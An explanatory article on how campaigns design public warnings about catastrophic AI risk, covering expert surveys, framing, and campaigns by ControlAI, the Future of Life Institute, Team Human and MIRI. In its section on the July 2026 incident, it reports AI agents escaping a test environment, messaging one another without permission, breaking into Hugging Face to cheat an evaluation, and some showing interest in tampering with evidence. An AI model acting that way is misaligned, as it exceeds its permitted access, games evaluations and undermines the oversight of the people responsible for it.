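# Branding and Design in Public Warnings about Catastrophic AI Risk

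## What makes a warning about AI catastrophe hard to design?

Public warnings about catastrophic AI risk are the posters, websites, book covers, films and short videos that organisations use to tell people that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. A poster on a station platform shows why they are hard to design. The designer has only the few seconds in which a commuter walks past to get across that a technology she uses every day might kill everyone. A picture of a robot with red eyes will probably catch her attention but may remind her of a film, and she almost certainly won't stop to read four paragraphs that explain the actual argument.

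### The claim, and how far experts disagree about it

Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic AI risk in which all humans die. Many authors instead write "existential risk", a wider term that also covers permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer control their future. The fear mostly concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that surpasses humans at essentially all mental tasks. It does not depend on the AI being malicious. AI systems follow goals that humans set but may do something dangerous or illegal to reach them, and people keep giving them more to do on their own, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). How an AI system would kill everyone is speculative. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures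 Project, a forecasting group, imagines a much smarter system tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks such an attempt would more likely fail, because one wrong step ruins the assembly of the virus.

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The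 median was 10%, with a quarter of respondents giving 1% or less and another quarter giving 25% or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field can't agree on anything. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the survey.

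Some researchers object to how surveys ask about existential risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, as Scientific American reported in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what one thing most worried them about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts defends the older method in its *FAQ*, saying that it gave respondents one of three differently worded questions at random and that each wording produced a median of 5% or 10% in 2023. The two surveys do not contradict each other, because a researcher can put a 10% chance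 on catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation.

Forecasts from other panels depend heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, a far lower threshold than extinction. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade not unreasonable but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

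There is therefore no agreed number for a designer to print on the poster. The commuter may not learn this if she checks the claim with a chatbot on her phone. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of them gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He suspects that the answers reflect published surveys. The commuter would probably come away thinking that researchers agree more than they do.

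### Exaggeration and understatement

Visual identity means the colours, typefaces, images and layout by which people recognise an organisation or campaign. Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue, in words or pictures, to encourage a particular reading of it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has framed the same danger in two different ways. In 2023 he signed a statement that sets extinction risk from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, hazards that governments already work on. He has also spoken of "playing Russian roulette with humanity", which brings to mind a reckless person with a gun. Colours and typefaces can also frame an issue. Yellow and black stripes suggest an industrial hazard, and a serif typeface on cream paper suggests a policy report.

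Critics of these designs mostly complain that they trivialise the risk or sensationalise it. A design trivialises a risk if it leads people to take it less seriously than the communicator's own evidence warrants, and sensationalises it if it presents the risk as more certain, more imminent or more lurid than that evidence warrants.

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on keeping AI systems to human intentions) at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In September 2026 he wrote that he personally saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Anthropic has assigned no such figure, and Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low, as Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*. A poster would sensationalise his claim if it credited the figure to Anthropic or showed a present-day chatbot as the killer. Stating his name, figure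 and timeframe would not be sensational, however much the poster upset people.

The same 10% figure would understate the view of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Soares told Scripps News that the death of literally everyone is the most likely outcome. A critic who thinks the risk is negligible, however, will find any extinction poster sensational, even one in a calmer typeface. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises a different objection. She told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof, so as not to resemble religious arguments.

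The word "sensational" thus often covers two separate complaints. One is that a campaign went beyond its own evidence, which a critic can support by comparing the poster with the campaign's reports. The other is that the evidence is poor, which is a dispute about the risk itself that no redesign can answer. A campaigner may also be sincerely certain on thin evidence, and a poster faithful to that certainty would still sensationalise. To test whether a poster is sensational, outsiders therefore have to judge how much the evidence supports, which partly returns them to the dispute about the risk.

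*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) examines the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of existential risk draws attention away from pressing current issues. Someone who holds this view could agree that a poster doesn't exaggerate the risk and still want it taken down.

### Five things a design can change

A poster can affect whether a commuter notices it (attention), whether she can later say what it claimed and why (understanding), how much she worries about the risk (concern), how likely she thinks it is (belief about likelihood), and whether she does anything about it, such as writing to a legislator (action). Designers easily confuse these effects because one would expect them to increase together.

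A design that draws more attention to a warning may not help people understand it. Suppose a campaign replaces a text poster with one showing a red-eyed robot, and twice as many commuters look up. When an interviewer at the exit asks what the poster was about, more of them than before say it was for a film. If the campaign counted only glances, it would miss this drop in understanding and order more robot posters.

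Large online audiences are also hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier resignation posts that made nearly the same argument. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, had roughly a million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to public anger about data centres and partly to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep encountering it. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the number of views is weak evidence of whether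 the warning was right or whether the people who saw it followed the reasoning.

People can also agree on how likely a catastrophe is but differ in how much it worries them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews with AI company staff. Someone else might hear 10% and take comfort in the 90% chance of survival.

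Public belief about AI catastrophe is also hard to measure. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in 2026 about a much smaller event, AI causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, they put the probability at only 35%, while the median expert put it at 62%. The samples and questions differ, but the two results seem inconsistent. Many people who call the end of humanity "somewhat likely" probably have no settled probability in mind.

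Believing a warning also doesn't settle what people will do, and a campaign could convince people of the danger who then want opposite responses to it. In the YouGov survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, interprets the figures as showing that people accept the warning and carry on as before. That may be a little unfair, because the system they fear does not exist yet, and it is not obvious that giving up a chatbot would delay it. Even experts who take the risk seriously disagree about how fast AI should develop. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about half of the researchers gave the worst outcomes a chance of 10% or more. Portfolio reports that when the group asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose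 a faster pace than the current one and 34% a slower one.

### Three audiences

Which of the five changes is worth aiming for depends on the audience. Some people already follow the debate about AI risk, some have seen it in the news and want to know more, and others have never thought about it.

People already engaged with AI risk tend to rate it much higher than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University talk. Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. The median was about 50%, ten times the median among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The wording of the question differed somewhat between the surveys, and the audience was self-selected. That self-selection is a problem for designers, because a campaign that tests its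 posters on its own supporters is testing them on people who already think such an outcome is about as likely as not.

These supporters also share a vocabulary. They know that "alignment" means getting an AI system to act on human intentions, and that "p(doom)" is slang for the probability one gives to an AI catastrophe. Someone from the Harvard audience would understand a black poster that said only "What's your p(doom)?" and might well photograph it. The commuter who has never considered the subject could take it for a video game advertisement. Even people who work in AI may not know the terms. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

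Interested newcomers have usually heard the claim and want to know the mechanism. The Los Angeles Times wrote its article for them, and it starts with how AI could destroy humanity. A web page can explain that better than a poster can. The third audience first needs to understand that the message is meant literally. Soares says that people often don't believe it when they hear that everyone could die, and films have made it easier for them to treat the idea as fiction. One researcher who answered O'Donovan and colleagues complained that people see AI as an evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". On the platform, the most useful thing to print may be a plain sentence saying that some of the people who build AI think future versions could kill everyone. That sentence would bore the engaged, who have read it many times.

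### The incident of July 2026

Until July 2026, designers had mostly hypothetical scenarios and laboratory experiments to point to. That month, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills under reduced safeguards and had meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, passed messages to one another without permission and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its own part on 21 July. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated at OpenAI's invitation, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages and about 700 joining the attack, according to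 SMARTmania. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". A campaign can now truthfully say that AI agents have taken dangerous actions that no human directed. Drawing the agents as assassins would be sensationalism, because they were trying to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Even a short warning can include the motive. The Los Angeles Times summarised the incident in one sentence and still said that the agents had acted "to solve a problem".

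## How have organisations designed their warnings?

Several recent campaigns about catastrophic AI risk use main images without robots. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, heads its website with a photograph of a city at night. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from new technology, lists among its projects a declaration that opens with a Van Gogh painting of a vineyard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose a close-up of a girl's eye. By contrast, an advertisement from the AI company Anthropic opened with a burning house and reminded viewers of a dystopian film, according to NDTV's *Thought It Was Satire* (2026).

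Designers who don't use images of robots need another way to make people care about an abstract danger. The best-known warning of 2023 relied on the names of experts. By late 2026, several campaigners were instead telling people that AI companies were making a decision about their lives without asking them. The table compares seven warnings from those years.

| Warning | Main image or device | Claim | Audience | Request |
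|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's statement (May 2023) | Signatures, no picture | Extinction risk from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority | Nobody in particular | None of the reader |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book (September 2025) | The title | Superhuman AI would kill everyone | General readers | That nobody build it |
| "Protect What's Human" films (February 2026) | Narration about children and work | People should have a say in the future of AI | American families and workers | Regulation of AI |
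| *The AI Doc*, a documentary (spring 2026) | Interviews, some with heads of AI companies | Governments and companies are deciding without the public | Cinema audiences | Adding one's voice on a website |
| ControlAI's website (August 2026) | City at night, press logos, lawmakers' names | Experts rank the extinction risk with nuclear war | Voters and lawmakers | A message to one's representative |
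| Team Human (October 2026) | Handprint, clouds, portraits of video creators | AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it | The creators' followers | A signature for a global slowdown |
| "Do Not Accept" (November 2026) | A girl's eye, a list of terms and conditions | AI companies are deciding everyone's future and will very likely kill everyone | The general public | A signature refusing the terms |

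### Experts' names

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 700 AI researchers and public figures signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list can impress readers without their having to follow any argument about AI. The company heads' signatures are especially persuasive to readers who expect them to play down the danger, but less so to those who suspect them of advertising.

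The sentence is short enough that people who disagree about nearly everything else could all sign it. *The Problem*, MIRI's long written case, reports that Hinton alone has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable and has also put the risk above 50% (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). But the sentence they could agree on gives no probability, no explanation of how AI could kill anyone and nothing for the reader to do. The commuter on the station platform would learn from it that important people are worried, but not why.

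In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the same format for a 30-word statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reported that Bengio and Hinton signed again, alongside the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the musician will.i.am. Because will.i.am is not an AI expert, his signature is evidence that the worry has spread beyond researchers, but not that it is justified.

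The letter was only 30 words long, but people still interpreted it in two ways. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it was not a ban "in the usual sense" and only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, cites the letter in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* as a sign of growing momentum behind an international ban.

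ControlAI gives visitors more of the argument. Its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war" over a photograph of a city at night. The photograph has no obvious connection with AI, so visitors have to learn about the threat from the words. Further down, ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, and says that it could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to control it. A visitor who knows nothing about the subject could follow this explanation.

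The headline, however, is stronger than the 2023 statement. "On par" suggests that AI and nuclear war are equally large risks. The signatories asked governments to give AI the same kind of priority as nuclear war, and someone could sign while thinking nuclear war a much more likely catastrophe. If ControlAI had the statement in mind, it overstated it. "Top experts say" also leaves out the many researchers who put the chance of extinction at 1% or less.

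Below the headline, ControlAI displays the logos of newspapers and magazines under the words "Featured in". The links include a Time article about a poll of the British public, a Washington Post story about influencers who warn of AI doom, and an NBC News piece on why watermarks won't stop deepfakes. A hurried visitor may well mistake this coverage for endorsement. The names of more than 125 British lawmakers are better evidence of support, because the lawmakers chose to back the campaign and anyone can check that they did. ControlAI attributes their support partly to thousands of messages from the public, and asks visitors to send their own.

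ControlAI's YouTube collaborations are very different in style from its sober website. It works with popular creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The videos on ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 together, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The creators already had large audiences, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the title helped. But the figures do explain why ControlAI would accept a title that reads like an advertisement. Miotti told the newspaper that there is a "massive awareness gap" and that new media are where people get their information.

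### Families, workers and creators

Signatures and press logos appeal to people who care what experts and newspapers think, and street protests have also had trouble reaching anyone else. At a rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, one placard read "PAUSE IS DEMANDED if you aren't CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a joke for people who remember how OpenAI's board explained its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* put the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, and argued that the field may not get what it wants without a broader base.

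The Future of Life Institute has spent $8 million trying to reach that base. In one of its 60-second "Protect What's Human" films, a narrator asks whether young Americans will still have the friendships, the teachers and the "first dates that shaped us", and says that machines cannot raise children and that "we should have a say". In another, a narrator says that "our hands built America", and the film closes with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI". *'Protect what's human'*, an article by Combs in The National, also reports that the campaign has the support of Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide and later settled. The institute responds to anyone who thinks the campaign is anti-technology by calling it "pro-human".

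None of the narration that Combs quotes mentions extinction or superintelligence, so the institute can hardly be accused of exaggerating those dangers. It may, however, be trivialising the risk, since a viewer could watch both films and conclude that the worst thing AI might do is spoil her children's friendships. The films are defensible as a campaign for regulation, which people may want for many reasons. But the institute could not then assume that a viewer who liked them worries about human extinction, since she might support a law on chatbots for teenagers and see no reason to stop anyone building superintelligence.

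The institute has taken the same approach in print. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens with Van Gogh's *The Red Vineyard*, in which workers pick grapes under a large yellow sun. The logos below it belong to groups that seldom appear together, including the Institute for Family Studies, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The slogan on the institute's home page is "Fighting for a human future". A statement the institute published in November 2026 is less warm. Its headline is *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, where "recursive self-improvement" refers to AI that can build its own successors.

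Team Human, a campaign that the Center for AI Safety supports, presents extinction alongside more familiar harms. Its *#TeamHuman* site displays a handprint and a bank of cloud beside the statement that AI could be the best thing ever to happen to humanity and "could also be the last". Visitors then read a series of questions, starting with how much of the internet has to be fake and how many artists have to compete with copies of themselves. The questions move on to scams, deepfakes and what algorithms do to children, and end with pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. Almost anyone can find something to dislike in this list, but a visitor who signs because of deepfakes counts the same as one who signs because of extinction.

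The three creators featured on the site give reasons that differ just as much. Only the channel Joseph's Machines talks about a loss of control. It cites the Hugging Face attack and adds that the AI systems did it "just to cheat on their evaluation". Lindsay Nikole signed "to protect the environment" and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation.

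Team Human advertises creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers, including 83 million for Mark Rober's channel and almost 26 million for Kurzgesagt's. Such a total counts a person once for each channel they follow, and subscribers may not have watched the video. The number of signatures would be a better measure of the campaign. The Center for AI Safety has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

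The organisers also give visitors reasons to think a response could work. They point to the treaty on nuclear weapons, the agreement that saved the ozone layer and the eradication of smallpox, and they propose to track AI chips as governments track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Their slogan is "slow down AI", but Miotti argues that simply slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. The two groups' positions are closer than they seem, because Team Human also wants nobody to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agree it is safe and the public consents.

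The Center for AI Safety gave musicians even more freedom in its song contest. In September 2026, it and HiiiWAV, a creative technology incubator in Oakland, offered $25,000 in prizes for new songs about living with AI, on subjects such as a romance with a chatbot or software that takes over the singer's work. The winner, Sasha Allen's "The Bluebirds", is a folk song about what people lose when machines take over the making of art. Only Maya Love Coppola's "ADAI", in third place, is about what happens when we build something we can no longer control. Bosko Kante, HiiiWAV's co-founder, argued that a song makes people feel what AI might do, while a policy paper can describe it. The contest's songs may well have that effect, but they are mostly about the loss of work and art.

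### A documentary with a call to action

The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* has more time than any poster or advertisement to explain the disagreement. Producers of *Everything Everywhere All at Once* made it, and they persuaded heads of AI companies to give interviews. The film also features Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, who is well known from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, an interview on Liron Shapira's Substack, Harris put the chance of a bad future at more than 50% if society does not change course.

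The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt has accused the film of false balance, which means presenting opposing views as more evenly supported than the evidence warrants. Counting the interviewees on each side would not settle whether she is right, because many of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys fall between the extremes. A film divided evenly between people who expect extinction and people who dismiss it would leave out those who think extinction is unlikely but the risk is still far too high. The surveys are also open to dispute, so people could agree on who appears in the film but still disagree about whether the selection is fair.

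The film's promoters want viewers to act, and direct them to a website where they can "demand a seat at the table". Ted Tremper, one of the producers, recalled that his father "actually fully got it" during a screening, leaning forward and saying "Wow". Shapira was less sure about audiences in general. He said that many people hear such discussions, agree, call them food for thought and walk away, and then the concern "kind of dissipates".

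MIRI (2026) saw the film mainly as a chance to spread its ideas and asked its newsletter readers to buy tickets for the opening weekend, so that more cinemas would show it for longer. Such requests are ordinary in film publicity, but this one means that the first weekend's takings would partly have measured how well the movement organises itself. MIRI still advertises the film in a banner above its own copy of *The Problem*, which is listed as a 39-minute read.

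### MIRI's rules for speaking plainly

Most of these organisations have to be judged by their finished designs, but MIRI explained its approach beforehand in a communications strategy published in 2024. Its objective was to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. The main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers and the general public, whom elected politicians want to please. MIRI also planned to keep talking to technical experts, because it wanted to be held to a high standard and thought only they could do that.

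MIRI's communications manager rejected advice from several people to be more diplomatic. The manager argued that many other organisations already give the public a watered-down version of what their staff believe in private, that audiences are tired of ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them, and that MIRI is asking for so much that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade anyone to do it. "We are direct and blunt and honest," the manager wrote, accepting that MIRI might lose some invitations as a result. MIRI is just as blunt about itself, telling visitors to its website that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency".

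Stating a claim bluntly does not add evidence for it. One commenter on the strategy, who put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, praised its honesty but complained that MIRI relies heavily on analogies and rarely makes predictions that can be checked before the catastrophe. Another replied that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it, just as the climate in 2100 is easier to predict than the weather in two months. A third agreed but pointed out that climate scientists also make predictions for earlier dates, such as 2040.

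MIRI still uses analogies when it addresses the public. In *Take Action*, it says that an engineer who is highly uncertain whether a bridge will collapse should not let vehicles onto it. The analogy is a fair way to ask who should bear the burden of proof, but it is less helpful for judging how dangerous AI is, because an engineer can calculate the load on a bridge and nobody can do the equivalent for superintelligence. MIRI would see that as another reason to stop, while the first commenter would be more inclined to doubt that MIRI knows what will happen.

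MIRI's 2024 strategy included plans for "a short, powerful book for general audiences". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published it in September 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*. Anyone who sees the cover reads the book's conclusion, which is rare for a book on policy. But the title is stronger than MIRI's own position. Bensinger and colleagues expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In a footnote to the 2024 strategy, MIRI also hopes that humanity will one day build smarter-than-human systems, once it knows how to do so safely. Adding the condition about current methods and the hope for safe systems would bring the title closer to what MIRI thinks, but would make it a worse title.

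The book's publicity drew on an unusually wide range of admirers. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, mention praise from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and say that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress. They marked the anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". The book was an instant bestseller, as they say, but MIRI told its newsletter readers that it might never have got onto the New York Times list without their help. A competition to create advertisements for the book later led to a dispute about their wording.

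### "Do Not Accept"

Some people at MIRI have long thought that its main problem is indifference. Even a sound argument does little to persuade people who won't start reading it. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, a former teacher who had joined MIRI as a writer called apathy the enemy and predicted that it "will be the death of us". The writer was also still struggling to find a voice for the job.

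In November 2026 MIRI launched "Do Not Accept", a campaign that appeals first to emotion. MIRI made it with Don't Panic, a London advertising agency that has worked mostly for charities. The agency's films include one for Shelter, the housing charity, in which a boy kneels in a school bathroom and sings, and one for Medical Aid for Palestinians about a doctor in Gaza. Its Creativebrief profile, *Don't Panic*, promises work that "guarantees share-ability". MIRI planned to show its film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, according to a press article discussed in *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, where many people concerned about AI risk write. In the article, MIRI's chief executive said that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence and that the campaign lets people see "what they're being signed up for".

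The website, MIRI's *Do not accept* (2026), imitates the terms and conditions that people agree to without reading. Text beside a still of the girl's eye, with an X reflected in it, says that AI companies are deciding our future and have signed everyone up to five terms. In early December 2026, the terms were that the companies' AI systems are already escaping their control, that the companies don't understand how the systems work, that they keep breaking their safety commitments, that "this will very likely kill everyone", and that the companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. The line "You don't have to accept this" appears under each term. Visitors can sign at the end by giving an email address, a town and, if they wish, a reason for not accepting.

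Much of the supporting material is solid. Ten cards compare safety promises with what happened afterwards, starting with Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause development that it could not make safe, which it dropped in 2026. MIRI gives the original wording and links to a news report, so a sceptical visitor can check both. It supports the first term with the Hugging Face attack, giving the number of agents and the finding that one in five showed interest in tampering with evidence. The summary on that card leaves out that the agents were trying to pass a test, which the YouTube channel included in one sentence.

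The evidence for the second term is more mixed. MIRI quotes a 2020 paper in which Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the design behind today's language models, attributes the success of some variants of it to "divine benevolence". Shazeer was almost certainly joking. Researchers do have trouble explaining why such systems behave as they do, but a visitor who recognises the joke may trust the rest of the page less.

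The fourth term, "this will very likely kill everyone", is the most problematic. MIRI sincerely believes this and is not exaggerating, but it wrote the terms in the companies' voice, with phrases such as "our AIs" and "our commitments", and the companies have not said it. The first evidence MIRI cites is the 2023 statement, in which the heads of three AI companies agreed that the risk of extinction deserves priority, but not that extinction is very likely. Most visitors will realise that no company drafted the contract, but they may still conclude that the companies privately expect to kill everyone.

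### Should the argument come first?

On 10 November rcc, an early and sympathetic critic of the film, welcomed MIRI's investment in advertising but doubted that this advertisement would convince anyone new to the subject. According to rcc, MIRI had not defined superintelligence in the film or on the website, and some viewers might confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. (A month later the word did not appear in any of the five terms.) MIRI also gave no argument in the film for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything we love. Viewers would have to visit the website for the full case, but the film gave them little reason to do so.

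rcc then clarified that the complaint was not about emotion as such. An emotional appeal normally shows people that something is happening, makes them feel bad about it and then asks them to help stop it. In this film, according to rcc, the sad feelings attach to human extinction and the request is to stop superintelligence, and MIRI never connects the two. The film therefore persuades people only that human extinction would be bad, which they already thought. To see the force of this, imagine an advertisement in which a family grieves for a child and the final caption is "Stop the new bypass". Viewers would be moved by the grief and puzzled about the bypass. If the child had been hit by a lorry on the road, one more shot would fix it.

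Caleb Biddulph, another LessWrong user, replied that the film seemed fine, because the movement already has plenty of ways in for people who enjoy intellectual arguments, and many others respond better when the emotion comes first and the explanation later. He thought viewers could make the missing connection themselves, since many distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* and similar films that AI might kill people. He also found the term "artificial superintelligence" fairly self-explanatory, and useful for making clear that MIRI doesn't mean today's chatbots.

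rcc agreed about the order and disagreed about the viewer. For an ordinary person, rcc argued, AI means unhelpful customer-service chatbots and jokes about made-up answers, and the Terminator has nothing to do with either. If that is right, a viewer who thinks of the Terminator will probably file the advertisement under fiction, which is the mistake MIRI most needs her to avoid. Biddulph's defence then relies on a film cliché to supply the reasoning that MIRI left out.

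Seth Herd offered a different defence, that any advertising is better than none. He argued that people in this culture learn what others care about partly from advertisements, so the absence of billboards suggests that hardly anyone cares. Even shouting "REMEMBER THE AI PROBLEM" would mean something to people who had already heard of the issue, for instance through news of the Hugging Face attack. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't extremely important to them yet. This gives Herd's defence some support, because a reminder doesn't need to explain the risk if it is only meant to make an existing worry a higher priority.

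The three of them were partly imagining different viewers. Herd had in mind someone who has read about the incident and needs some prompting, while rcc was thinking of someone whose only experience of AI is arguing with a chatbot about a parcel. The film could work for the first viewer and confuse the second. All three also regularly read a forum about AI risk, so they can't see the film as a newcomer would. rcc's argument for connecting extinction with superintelligence more clearly seems stronger, because it would take only one more sentence and wouldn't make the film less effective for Herd's viewer.

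### Has MIRI followed its own strategy?

In one respect, MIRI's campaign follows its 2024 strategy. The strategy distinguishes "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, which follows the news and soon disappears, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years. MIRI hoped that newcomers would first meet its message in a wave, become interested and look up the rock. Biddulph's "emotion first, argument later" is a similar idea. MIRI has also been producing more waves. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, MIRI asks readers to share new graphics "far and wide" and reports that a clip from Soares's Harvard talk went viral on TikTok. The plan fails if people watch the film and never visit the site, so rcc's third objection matters by MIRI's own standards too.

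MIRI has also remained candid, warning that "This will very likely kill everyone". No other group in the table has used wording as strong, and the only match is on the cover of MIRI's own book. The Future of Life Institute and Team Human both introduce the subject more gently. MIRI did not copy them, although its closing line, "For a human future, do not accept the terms", would fit on the institute's home page.

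MIRI departs from its strategy in how it argues. In 2024 it wanted to hire only communicators who "restrict themselves to valid arguments", and it had ruled out political theatre. MIRI (2025) still described its goal as helping humanity make "smart and sober decisions". If the film contains no argument, as rcc reports, it does not meet the standard MIRI set for its communicators, although the website partly makes up for this. The invented contract is theatre, and in its fourth term MIRI attributes its own belief to others. MIRI could have kept the contract and still met its strategy's plain standard of honesty by writing "We think this will very likely kill everyone" under its own name.

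MIRI has also changed its position on protest. In the strategy, it ruled out investing in grass-roots campaigns and demonstrations because they did not suit its strengths. It now asks supporters to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington. The march will go ahead only if 100,000 others make the same pledge.

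## Do pictures of menacing robots change what people think about AI?

Pictures of menacing robots probably change people's opinions of AI only slightly, and mainly when the accompanying text is also about danger. The evidence is thin, and the best experiment dates from March 2020. Campaigners who avoid pictures of robots, as ControlAI and MIRI do on their websites, therefore have little proof that using one would have hurt their campaigns. They have better arguments about the message such a picture would convey.

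### How common are the robots?

Critics of robot pictures usually begin by complaining that they are everywhere. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre, described the Terminator as "the image of choice" for many British news outlets when they discuss AI safety. It attributed this partly to economics, because news organisations that are short of time and advertising income use familiar, sensational stock pictures. These conclusions came from four workshops with more than 150 experts, and the report did not count any pictures.

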